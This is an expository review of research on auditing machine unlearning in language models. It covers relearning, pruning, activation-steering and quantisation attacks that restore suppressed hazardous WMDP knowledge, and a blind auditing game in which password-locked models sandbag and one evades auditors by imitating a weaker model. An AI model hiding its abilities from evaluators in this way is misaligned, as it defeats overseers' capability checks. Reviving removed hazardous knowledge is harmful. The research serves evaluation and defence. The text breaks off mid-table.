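Deeb and Roger tested Llama-3-8B after three kinds of unlearning: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Their facts included the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a broad academic test, and 785 WMDP questions left after they removed any that seemed to overlap. Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. For the academic questions, they trained on some subject areas and tested on another. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact in every format.

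The recovery rate of at least 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, after both had the same extra training. This ratio overstates recovery because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. In the invented example, the unlearned model's rate would be 78/96, or 81%, but even the never-taught model's would be 29/96, or 30%. Subtracting the never-taught score from both numbers gives (78 − 29)/(96 − 29), or 73%. If the original model in the real experiment scored 60% and guessing gave 25%, the same correction would reduce 88% to about 79%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

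Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still restored much of its accuracy on questions about the years in which events happened.

The result was different for birth years that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy with the same recovery training. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete ignorance would produce. These two methods may therefore have removed the facts, or hidden them in a way that the test could not undo. Many experiments, including those that use TOFU's invented authors, also teach the facts by fine-tuning,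 so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training.

The birth-year result also shows how sensitive the test is to its data. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared with more than one birth year, and retraining recovered the facts after every method. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to remove the duplicates, which eliminated most of the recovery for two of the three methods.

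Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used much less training. They took a version of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU and made two more versions themselves, one with NPO and one that they only trained to refuse hazardous questions. They then tried several ways of reversing each. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%:

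| Treatment | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The retain set contained general biology. Fine-tuning on ten of its texts raised the RMU model's score by almost 32 points, or about 400 more correct answers, far more than a model could learn from ten texts. Training on 1,000 retain texts restored all three models completely. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

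In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models scored 50 to 55% on WMDP when they saw only the answer options. Several scores in the table are no higher than that, so the models may have reached them partly by regaining the ability to use clues in the options. The RMU model's scores above 60% are harder to explain this way.

### Relearning from public text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary public information could bring back hazardous knowledge in unlearned models. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from them. They checked that this text did not directly answer any test question. After training the unlearned models on it, they asked them 70 WMDP questions, leaving out the answer options so that these gave no clues, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from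 1 to 10.

Zephyr-7B's average rating was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.3 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 6.2 after the extra training. With NPO, it was 1.3 after unlearning and 5.0 after the extra training. Three other methods gave similar results. The ratings measure willingness to answer as well as recovered facts. The original model partly declined to help with at least one question, so a relearned model could score higher just by being more willing to answer. Hu and colleagues also did not give the same training to a model that had never learned the hazardous material.

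Their experiment with a Harry Potter novel is more convincing. They trained a Llama model to recite an excerpt, applied unlearning, and then trained it on general facts about the characters that contained none of the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after gradient ascent and rose to 0.78 after the training on general facts. With NPO, it fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72. The general facts could not have taught the model the novel's exact wording.

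Hu and colleagues found that recovery depends on how strongly the model has linked two pieces of information. They taught a model lists of names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", made it forget the lists, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" in every test after 17 steps of retraining. It did so 23% of the time when the pair had appeared three times, and never when the pair had appeared once. A relearning test may therefore miss facts that a model learned only weakly.

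These experiments come from early research on unlearning in language models, but later results have been similar. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that relearning consistently brings back a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge.

### Why harmless text revives forgotten answers

Yoon, Hong and colleagues found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) that the form of the sentences used in fine-tuning matters more than their subject. This counts against the obvious explanation for these results, that the model recovers forgotten knowledge because the text is on a related subject.

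In one experiment, researchers made a Llama model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by fine-tuning it on two kinds of text. The first consisted of other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second consisted of questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first kind recovered none of the names, even though the text contained them. Training on the second kind recovered the forgotten names after only a few updates.

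Yoon and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss on different parts of the forgotten answers. Every answer used a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. A model that can no longer produce the phrase rarely reaches the name, but training on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the model then produces the forgotten name as well.

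An earlier benchmark had suggested that fine-tuning on closely related text recovers knowledge best, but Yoon and colleagues note that it gave different texts different amounts of training. When they equalised the number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

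They then rewrote the forget questions in many forms before applying unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, training on other authors' names no longer brought the forgotten names back. This does not prove that the names were gone, because rewriting the questions also made them less like the relearning text, which may have weakened the relearning test. Average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical.

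An auditor should therefore train on text in the same form as the facts under test, and try several forms if nobody knows which one the unlearning used. The split-facts test uses the same form for both sets of facts, which may be one reason it recovers so much knowledge.

### Whether training reveals facts or teaches them

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that relearning tests can teach a model things it did not know. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's invented authors existed, so it could not know anything about them. After they trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, it did significantly better on questions about others, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

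Researchers have shown that even a prompt can add information. They trained a Llama model to memorise the WMDP biology questions, then used an automated search to find a string of text that improved this model's answers. When they put the string before the questions for the ordinary Llama model, which had not memorised the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. It is unclear whether the string supplied answers or just helped the model use the clues in the options.

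Feng and colleagues are right that a rise in accuracy alone is not enough, but their objection does not account for all the evidence. They say the five texts that restored RMU to 62.4% came from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues took them from the forget set. The result for ten retain texts, 61.6%, is almost as high and avoids this problem.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten data as a proper control. They trained models to sort pictures into ten classes, including aeroplanes, then made them forget some unusual aeroplane pictures. Afterwards, the models classified about 50% of those pictures correctly. Further training on only the remaining pictures raised this to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. The control models, which had never seen the forgotten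 pictures, stayed at about 50% after the same training, so the extra training could not have taught the unlearned models to recognise those pictures.

With typical pictures of aeroplanes, the unlearned models behaved much like the never-taught ones. A model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that particular picture, so typical examples are a poor test of whether unlearning has worked. For the same reason, a test of a language model would need to avoid facts that the model could easily guess.

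### Recovery without teaching

Another answer to the objection is to change a model without training it on any text. Łucki and colleagues did this by *pruning*, or setting some of the weights to zero. They estimated how much each weight in the unlearned models mattered for hazardous text and for general questions, then removed those that mattered only for hazardous text. Removing 0.9% of the weights raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%, so those weights had evidently been helping to block the answers. If unlearning had worked by erasing facts, removing them should have done further damage.

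They also compared activations in the original and unlearned models, found the average difference at each layer, and removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. This raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, without changing any weights.

Both methods use hazardous texts to decide what to remove, so they could add a little information. *Quantisation*, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, avoids this because its common forms use no text about the forgotten facts. Four-bit quantisation allows each weight only 16 values. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the nearest allowed value to both is 0.5, rounding removes the change.

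Researchers reported in 2024 that four-bit quantisation restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. A later small experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU found the same and also tried removing the smallest 20% of the weights. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the forgotten answers:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After 4-bit rounding | After pruning |
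|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The original model gave these answers a probability of 0.99, and a reference model that had never been taught them gave 0.10. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which would explain why rounding removed less of its effect. Finer, eight-bit rounding had almost no effect on any of the models. One person ran this experiment on a single benchmark, so the exact figures need confirming. However, rounding could not have taught a model the biographies of invented authors.

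Quantisation is also a practical concern because people routinely use it to run models on cheaper hardware. A developer could test an unlearned model at full precision, find no sign of the targeted knowledge, and release a quantised version that has it.

### When a higher score is not recovered knowledge

Training on unrelated material can also raise scores sharply. In another small experiment, a researcher trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, which contain no hazardous biology. The RMU version's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its score on a general test fell by about three points.

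The same training raised the gradient-difference version's score from 26.4% to 54.1%. But its score on the general test also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had left it scoring no better than chance on almost every subject, and the mathematics training seems to have repaired its general ability to answer questions. An auditor therefore has to test the model on unrelated subjects before treating a higher score as evidence of specific hidden knowledge.

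Removing a direction from a model's activations sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. The same researcher read what two of the models wrote in these cases. The reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40% of these answers from the RMU model and 47% from a variant of it. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the answer, made no sense or did not support it. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

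These percentages may understate how much knowledge came back. On questions the models answered correctly both before and after the change, only 60 to 63% of their answers came with sound reasoning, so some of the poor explanations reflect general damage from unlearning rather than lucky guesses. The samples were also small, but the result is still a good reason not to count every newly correct answer letter as a recovered fact.

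Other tests of RMU had similar results. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences with the forgotten information. Feng and colleagues used a prompt that raised an RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but its accuracy was 26.3% when it had to write the answer itself. Testing a model that was never taught the information in both formats would help show whether this gap reflects partial knowledge or only a change in how the RMU model handles multiple choice.

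### Facts the test can miss

A model can also pass the split-facts test while its weights still hold the facts. The test works only if training a model to reveal some facts also makes it reveal others. If a model hid each fact with a separate mechanism, perhaps in different layers, undoing one mechanism would leave the other facts hidden.

Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case. They trained the first half of a model's layers to learn invented birth years, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birth years but not others. The facts therefore had to be in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% for the hidden birth years but was still 82% for the others, so the model had not simply learned to hide every birth year. Retraining on some of the hidden facts quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one artificial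 model, and a developer who knew about the test could design a harder case.

Some methods are designed to make a model resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one, RepNoise, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after trying many more training settings. A negative result from a single setting is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The test might also miss knowledge that a model produces only in response to a secret trigger, if the extra training leaves that condition in place.

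A gain after fine-tuning shows that the knowledge was present, but not why the model failed to give it. Fine-tuning might undo unlearning, or it might make a sandbagging model start answering honestly. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, suspected sandbaggers were trained on a single example. To choose a cut-off for the gain, an auditor needs models with known histories, such as those Kaleem built.

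### Savings in human memory

Psychologists have used relearning to look for inaccessible memories since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments on his own memory. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and measured how long he took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, give the formula for what he called *savings*:

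*Q* = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*

*L* is the time Ebbinghaus originally took to learn a list, and *L*ₜ is the time he took to relearn it later. Savings would be 1 if he could still recite the list and 0 if relearning took as long as the original learning. After a day, his savings were 0.337, so material that first took him 1,270 seconds would have taken about 842 seconds to relearn, even if he could no longer recite it. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* found a very similar pattern, except that savings after 31 days were much lower.

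A person can show savings in relearning without any feeling of remembering. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, a man relearned lists of adjectives from his dissertation 67 years later. He learned them better in their original order, although he did not realise he had used them before. The researchers call the result only suggestive because it comes from one person.

Restudying part of what they once learned can also help people recall the rest, as in the split-facts test on models. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information*, participants restudied some of the items they had learned earlier. Immediately afterwards, they recalled the other items about as well as they had just after first studying them, but those memories then began to fade again.

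Savings, the faster relearning of forgotten material, appeared in artificial neural networks long before modern language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work from the 1980s and 1990s in which training on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. In the paper's own experiments, the same fine-tuning sometimes made old facts inaccessible and then restored them, although the effect will probably be weaker on real data. A model can therefore lose access to facts and regain it even if nobody has tried to suppress them.

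An auditor could apply Ebbinghaus's formula to a model by letting *L* be the number of training steps that a reference model, never taught the facts, needs to reach a certain accuracy, and *L*ₜ the number that the unlearned model needs. If these were 2,000 and 100, savings would be 0.95. Without the reference model, the 100 steps would be hard to interpret, because some facts are easy to learn even for a model that never knew them. Deeb and Roger make this criticism of earlier studies that measured only relearning speed.

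Murre and Chessa prove that savings (*Q*) do not depend on how well a person first learned the material, but their proof assumes that learning happens at a constant rate. Language models often improve in bursts, so a model with a *Q* of 0.8 does not necessarily store twice as much knowledge as one with a *Q* of 0.4.

### Models that never learned the material

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text show how a model behaves when it lacks most of the relevant knowledge. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on 24,453 scientific documents about biological threats, the subject they had filtered out. This is a harder test than the split-facts test because the documents directly teach the knowledge that the filter removed.

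The filtered models still resisted recovery after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in models that had learned the subject. The filtered models had little or no earlier learning to speed up relearning, an effect Ebbinghaus called savings.

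This resistance has limits, because someone who can run 10,000 training steps could probably run more, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting enough good text on truly dangerous subjects may be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost. They tested only fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies now release.

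An auditor who used only multiple-choice questions could have wrongly concluded that even these filtered models were hiding knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations to improve their answers, accuracy rose surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge answers without seeing the options side by side. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models general tricks for multiple choice.

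The filtered models succeeded when the prompt contained the answer, in a test of 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who could read the summary of a particular scientific paper. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them, so a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still help someone who gives it the right documents or lets it search for them.

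A useful extra test is to put the answer in the prompt. A model that only lacks the knowledge should then answer correctly, provided it can read the passage. When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models stopped answering even when the prompt included the summary. Such a failure indicates that something is blocking the subject, but not that the weights contain knowledge of it, since these models had never learned most of the material.

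## How the tests perform on models whose knowledge is known

A test score is hard to interpret until somebody has measured it in a model that holds the facts and in one that does not. In Kaleem's early work, the first version of the tests scored GPT-2 Small at 38% on the birth cities of 48 invented people, which it had just learned. The low score came from a software error that would have looked like successful forgetting in an unlearned model. The code put filler in front of shorter prompts so that it could process several at once, and GPT-2 then processed their words as if they came later in the text. For one prompt, this cut the probability of the right city from 99.9% to 1.9%. After the fix, the model scored 100%.

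### Models with present, absent and suppressed facts

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each one a birth city from a list of 12. GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model about five times as large, learned the cities of 108 of them. The plan was to make the models forget 48 of these people and remember the other 60. The remaining 48 people were controls, whom no model learned about. Kaleem then made three versions of each model, so that the state of the 48 facts was known in advance:

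| Version | How Kaleem made it | State of the 48 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Trained on all 108 people | The model gives the right cities |
| Absent | Trained from the same starting point on only the 60 people to be remembered | Never learned |
| Suppressed | Trained on all 108 people, then unlearned with NPO while the lower layers stayed frozen | Still in the lower layers, but missing from the answers |

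Freezing the lower layers guarantees suppression because, for any prompt, the frozen layers compute exactly the same activations as in the model that knows the facts. Any trace of the city in those activations therefore remains. On GPT-2, Kaleem froze all but the last layer in one version and the first nine of 12 layers in another.

A comparison is fair only if the models have forgotten about as much and been damaged about as much. Kaleem therefore used the earliest point in each run at which the model named the right city for at most 15% of the forgotten people, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the others, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Many runs never reached such a point. Gradient difference did not reach one on either model, and RMU reached one only on Qwen3, after Kaleem allowed it 1,500 training steps instead of 600. NPO reached one in two of three runs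 on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 Kaleem had to relax the limit on damage to include all three runs.

For each test, Kaleem compared the scores for the 48 forgotten people in an unlearned model with those for the same people in the never-taught one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the test cannot tell the two models apart. The ranges cover both GPT-2 and Qwen3, except for RMU:

| Test | Suppressed on purpose | After NPO | After RMU (Qwen3 only) |
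|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, original wording | 0.52–0.55 | – | – |
| Right answers, new wording | 0.51–0.58 | – | – |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, best middle layer | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

Asking questions did not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught one, because the suppressed models answered about as badly, even when Kaleem reworded the questions. Probes, the logit lens and relearning did distinguish them. Other copies of the never-taught model, trained with different random choices, mostly scored close to 0.5, so ordinary variation between training runs does not explain the result.

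This was an easy test for the logit lens, however, because it read middle layers that Kaleem had deliberately left unchanged. A high score shows mainly that the lens can find the cities in a model that knows them. The last-layer probe's result is more impressive because unlearning had altered that layer. An unlearning method that changed every layer might hide the facts from both tests.

Known cases can also expose a bad test. An earlier version of Kaleem's work judged unlearning by how far activations moved, which does not show what information they still carry. It counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if activations for those people moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations for the controls. Kaleem tried this rule on *LEACE*, a mathematical procedure that provably removes all the information about the city that a linear probe could read. On GPT-2 the ratio was only 1.08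 to 1.40, so a real removal failed the test. On Qwen3 a suppressed model passed even though its first 27 layers were untouched.

### When probes and relearning disagree

After RMU, Qwen3's last-layer probe score was exactly what the never-taught model would give, so someone who used only the probe would have concluded that the cities were gone. But training the model on half of the forgotten people and testing it on the other half gave a relearning score of 0.82, which is evidence that the cities were still there. The logit lens also showed a partial trace in the middle layers. Kaleem suggests that RMU removes the pattern that a linear probe detects but leaves the weights close to a state in which the model knows the facts.

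Kaleem reports the same disagreement for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. On Qwen3, relearning scored 0.58 to 0.61 and the last-layer probe 0.57 to 0.62, so the two tests barely disagreed. With 48 people in each group, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.06. Kaleem relies on a second scale, where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the model that knows the facts. NPO scored at most 0.11 with a probe at about three quarters of the model's depth, and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. But a model that already answers every question has almost no room to improve, so its relearning gain is a poor choice for the top of the scale. One of the two NPO runs on GPT-2 gives better support, with a relearning AUROC of 0.69.

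*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* counted a similar fall in recognition after RMU as erasure, but under its definition knowledge can count as erased even if fine-tuning could restore it. A positive control still scored 0.75, so the probe was still working. Both studies found that the probes' recognition fell, but Kaleem's relearning result is a reason not to call this fall erasure.

Other ways of reading activations, such as the generative probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues, can also detect what linear probes miss. In image classifiers, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that an unlearning method called SCRUB appeared almost perfect when tested with a linear probe. The probe recovered the forgotten class 46% of the time, about as often as in a model retrained without that class, and the kept classes 98% of the time. Other comparisons of the activations still distinguished the unlearned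 model from the retrained one.

Kaleem's study is small. The models have 124 million and 596 million weights, every fact is a single word, and the RMU result comes from one run. Kaleem tested relearning on only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much the relearning score would vary between such models. The models also learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look more thorough on facts learned that way.

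### Over-suppression

Only the test in the last row of the table flagged every unlearned model. Its AUROC is far below 0.5 because unlearning made the correct cities less probable than they are in a never-taught model. On GPT-2, their log-probabilities averaged −9 nats in the never-taught model and −33 and −36 in the two NPO runs. Measuring this *over-suppression* requires only output probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison.

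In the first NPO run, the log probability of the right city was 24 nats below the never-taught level for the forgotten people and 16 nats below it for the controls. General damage to the model therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 24-nat gap, and only 8 nats were specific to the forgotten people. RMU did less general damage, and nearly 7 nats of its 8-nat gap were specific to the forgotten people.

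Over-suppression shows that someone has tampered with a model's answers, but it may not show that the facts remain. No model in the experiment was known to have learned the facts and then truly lost them, so Kaleem could not test how such a model would score. Unlearning might also make a model less likely to name any city, including the right one, for the people it was meant to forget.

Kaleem's measure covers only the right city. A better test would compare the right city with the other 11 for the same person. If a model consistently ranked the right city last, its weights would have to contain information about which city was right. The suppressed GPT-2 models still ranked the right city first for about 15% of the forgotten people, compared with 2 to 6% for the never-taught models, so unlearning had not moved it to last place for everyone.

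### A certificate that the ideal model could not pass

Unlearning is supposed to make a model match one that was never taught the facts, so any certificate for successful unlearning should pass a never-taught model. Yang and Yeung checked whether theirs did. They trained each of nine small models five times, for 45 cases. In each case, the model learned four made-up facts that it would later have to forget and four that it should keep. The never-taught reference was trained identically, but without the first four facts.

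Their certificate had three conditions. The model had to pass a screen for signs of the forgotten facts, and its average loss on the kept facts could be at most 0.5 nats. It also had to pass a *round trip*, in which they taught it the forgotten facts again and compared its predictions with those of the original taught model. If unlearning had removed only those facts, teaching them again should restore the original model.

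| Condition | Never-taught reference passed | Taught model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for forgotten facts | 43 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Loss on kept facts | 11 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Round trip | 7 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All three | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Only the screen worked. The limit on kept facts was too strict because the taught models had never learned those facts that well. The models' median loss on them was 1.20 nats, or a probability of about 30% for the right answer, while the limit required about 61%. The round trip failed because any extra training changes a model. When Yang and Yeung trained the taught model further on facts it already knew, its predictions usually drifted past the limit, and longer training generally made the drift worse.

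Only three of 820 unlearned models passed all the conditions, but the check on the reference showed that the pass marks were at fault. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show whether the unlearned models were good.

### How much two retrained models differ

Two models trained on exactly the same text can differ because computers round numbers during training, with results that vary slightly each time. Yang and Yeung trained three never-taught references for one model in each of five families and compared their losses on the facts. In the median family, the difference was at most 0.93 nats for 90% of the facts. Across families, this limit ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. A difference of 0.93 nats means one reference gave an answer about 2.5 times as much probability as another. At 2.92 nats, the ratio is about 19.

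This *retraining noise* limits how precise any test can be. If two models that never learned a fact differ by 0.9 nats, a test cannot fairly fail an unlearned model for differing from one of them by 0.5 nats.

Yang and Yeung then set new pass marks based on the retrained references' results, with an allowance for noise. This time 38 of the 820 models passed, but 29 of them came from the Qwen family, which had the largest allowance because its references varied the most. When every family was given the smallest allowance, only four models passed. The allowances are rough estimates because each family had just three retrained references.

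### How many comparison facts a screen needs

The screen compares the forgotten facts with made-up facts that no model has learned. For each fact, it subtracts the base model's loss from the unlearned model's loss, then ranks the differences. The base model knew neither kind of fact. If the forgotten facts cluster at the low end, the unlearned model predicts them more easily than unknown facts and has probably kept some knowledge of them.

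A test based on ranks can never give a result more extreme than all the forgotten facts coming first. With *m* forgotten facts and *n* comparison facts, the probability of this happening by chance is

*p* = 1 / C(*m* + *n*, *m*)

where C(*m* + *n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* places the forgotten facts take. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models in each case. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they needed a probability of at most 0.05/20, or 0.25%, before they could exclude the first one. The table shows what is possible with four forgotten facts:

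| Comparison facts | Possible arrangements | Smallest probability | Can the screen exclude a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 1.43% | No |
| 8 | 495 | 0.20% | Yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.02% | Yes |

With four comparison facts, the screen excluded none of the 820 models, and it could not have excluded even a model that knew every answer. With 16, it excluded 498. Adding comparison facts takes little work because nobody has to train a model on them. However, a screen that meets the formula's minimum can still miss small amounts of leftover knowledge.

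The comparison facts must also be as hard to guess as the forgotten ones. When Yang and Yeung tried their screen on TOFU, it excluded every unlearned model in all three runs. A reference model that had never seen the forgotten questions had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 nats on them, because TOFU's answers follow a recognisable style. Its loss on new comparison questions was about 8 nats. A model could therefore have a much lower loss on the forgotten questions than on the comparison questions without having learned the answers.

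### Passing the screen and matching the reference

The 322 models that remained after the screen had shown no significant signs of the forgotten facts, which is a weaker result than matching a model that never learned them. Of these models, 28% did match, according to an *equivalence test*. This test requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a set limit, here the median retraining noise of 0.93 nats. Across all 322 models, the median gap between forgotten and comparison facts was 1.93 nats.

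A model can also pass because somebody hid its knowledge. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 nats from the taught models' scores for the forgotten answers, and 28 of these 45 models passed the screen. Of those, 12 also passed the checks for equivalence and damage to other abilities, although all 12 still had their knowledge.

They also built a system that sent any question naming a forgotten subject to the base model and all other questions to the taught model. The system still held the facts, but nobody could get them by asking. The screen detected this system in 35 of 45 cases, because the two models differed slightly even on facts that neither had learned. Yang and Yeung expect that the models with penalised answers would relearn the facts immediately, but they did not test this.

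### Two results with opposite signs

The gap of 2.82 nats that Kaleem cites from Yang and Yeung as over-suppression is evidence of the opposite, because Yang and Yeung report losses and Kaleem reports log probabilities. A lower loss means that the right answer is more likely, while a lower log probability means that it is less likely.

Suppose a model that never learned a fact has a loss of 6 nats on it, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25%. The unlearned model's loss, 2.82 nats lower, would be 3.18, or a probability of 4.2%. The unlearned model gives the right answer about 17 times as much probability as the never-taught one, so it has kept some of the knowledge. Yang and Yeung also interpret their result this way.

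Another of their results does support Kaleem. When they applied gradient ascent and NPO strongly enough, the loss on forgotten facts rose far above the reference's. Unlearning can therefore leave this loss either too high or too low.

### A blind audit of five models

Kaleem, like Yang and Yeung, knew the state of every model tested. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, Taylor, Black and colleagues describe a game in which one team built five models and another team, who didn't know the models' state, had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers were password-locked models. The builders also gave two of the three honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious.

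The auditors had 160 combined working hours to study transcripts, vary the prompts and read activations. They then had another 80 hours when they could also train the models. They weren't told their results between the two stages. A judgment counted as correct if they were at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was sandbagging.

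| Model | True state | Confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, but switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly without training and two with it. Coin tosses would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first score does not prove that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing. The builders had also designed the models to mislead the auditors. In an easier practice game, the auditors had caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared all three honest models. They may also have overstated their confidence, because the rules rewarded high numbers.

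Cedar fooled the auditors because it had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. It made the mistakes that model would normally make, and the auditors concluded that only Cedar, of the five models, should be released. They made the opposite error with Yew, mistaking real weakness for sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted comparison, with extra layers that did nothing, and they expected a model of its size to do better.

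Changing the prompts made it harder to tell which models were hiding knowledge. The auditors tried worked examples and 16 other instructions, some of which, such as verses from the Bible, should not have helped an honest model. Honest models often improved anyway, and some gained more than Cedar did. Probes trained to recognise deception were more useful and gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to change their verdict.

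Training worked better. The auditors trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. This restored Cedar's performance on every task they tried. They ran out of time before trying it on the hacking puzzles, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only 13 points of ability, so the size of a gain can greatly overstate how much a model was holding back.

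Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score on the test, which would make a model look better even if its ability had not changed. Training a model on a single example is a good way to bring out hidden ability, but a gain does not prove that the model was sandbagging.

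The example sometimes also had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on those puzzles, did not improve on them after training on other tasks. An auditor who did not train Oak on the hacking puzzles would have missed its sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues warn that their results cannot be used to estimate error rates, because the two games involved only ten models and one group of auditors. Another limitation is that the builders had trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might leave clues in its written reasoning or resist training more successfully.

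### Error rates side by side

Some studies of people report results on the same scale as the studies of models. *How to detect concealed crime knowledge* (2022) tried a new kind of forced choice test alongside a concealed information test. The AUROC was 0.81 for the forced choice test, 0.83 for the concealed information test and 0.91 for both together. The table lists these results with others for people and models. A dash means the study doesn't give that figure.

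| Test | One result covers | Holders caught | Non-holders cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | | |
| CIT in the laboratory (*Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*) | A person | 83% | 96% | – |
| CIT after a staged theft (Celniak and colleagues) | A person | 88% | 88% | – |
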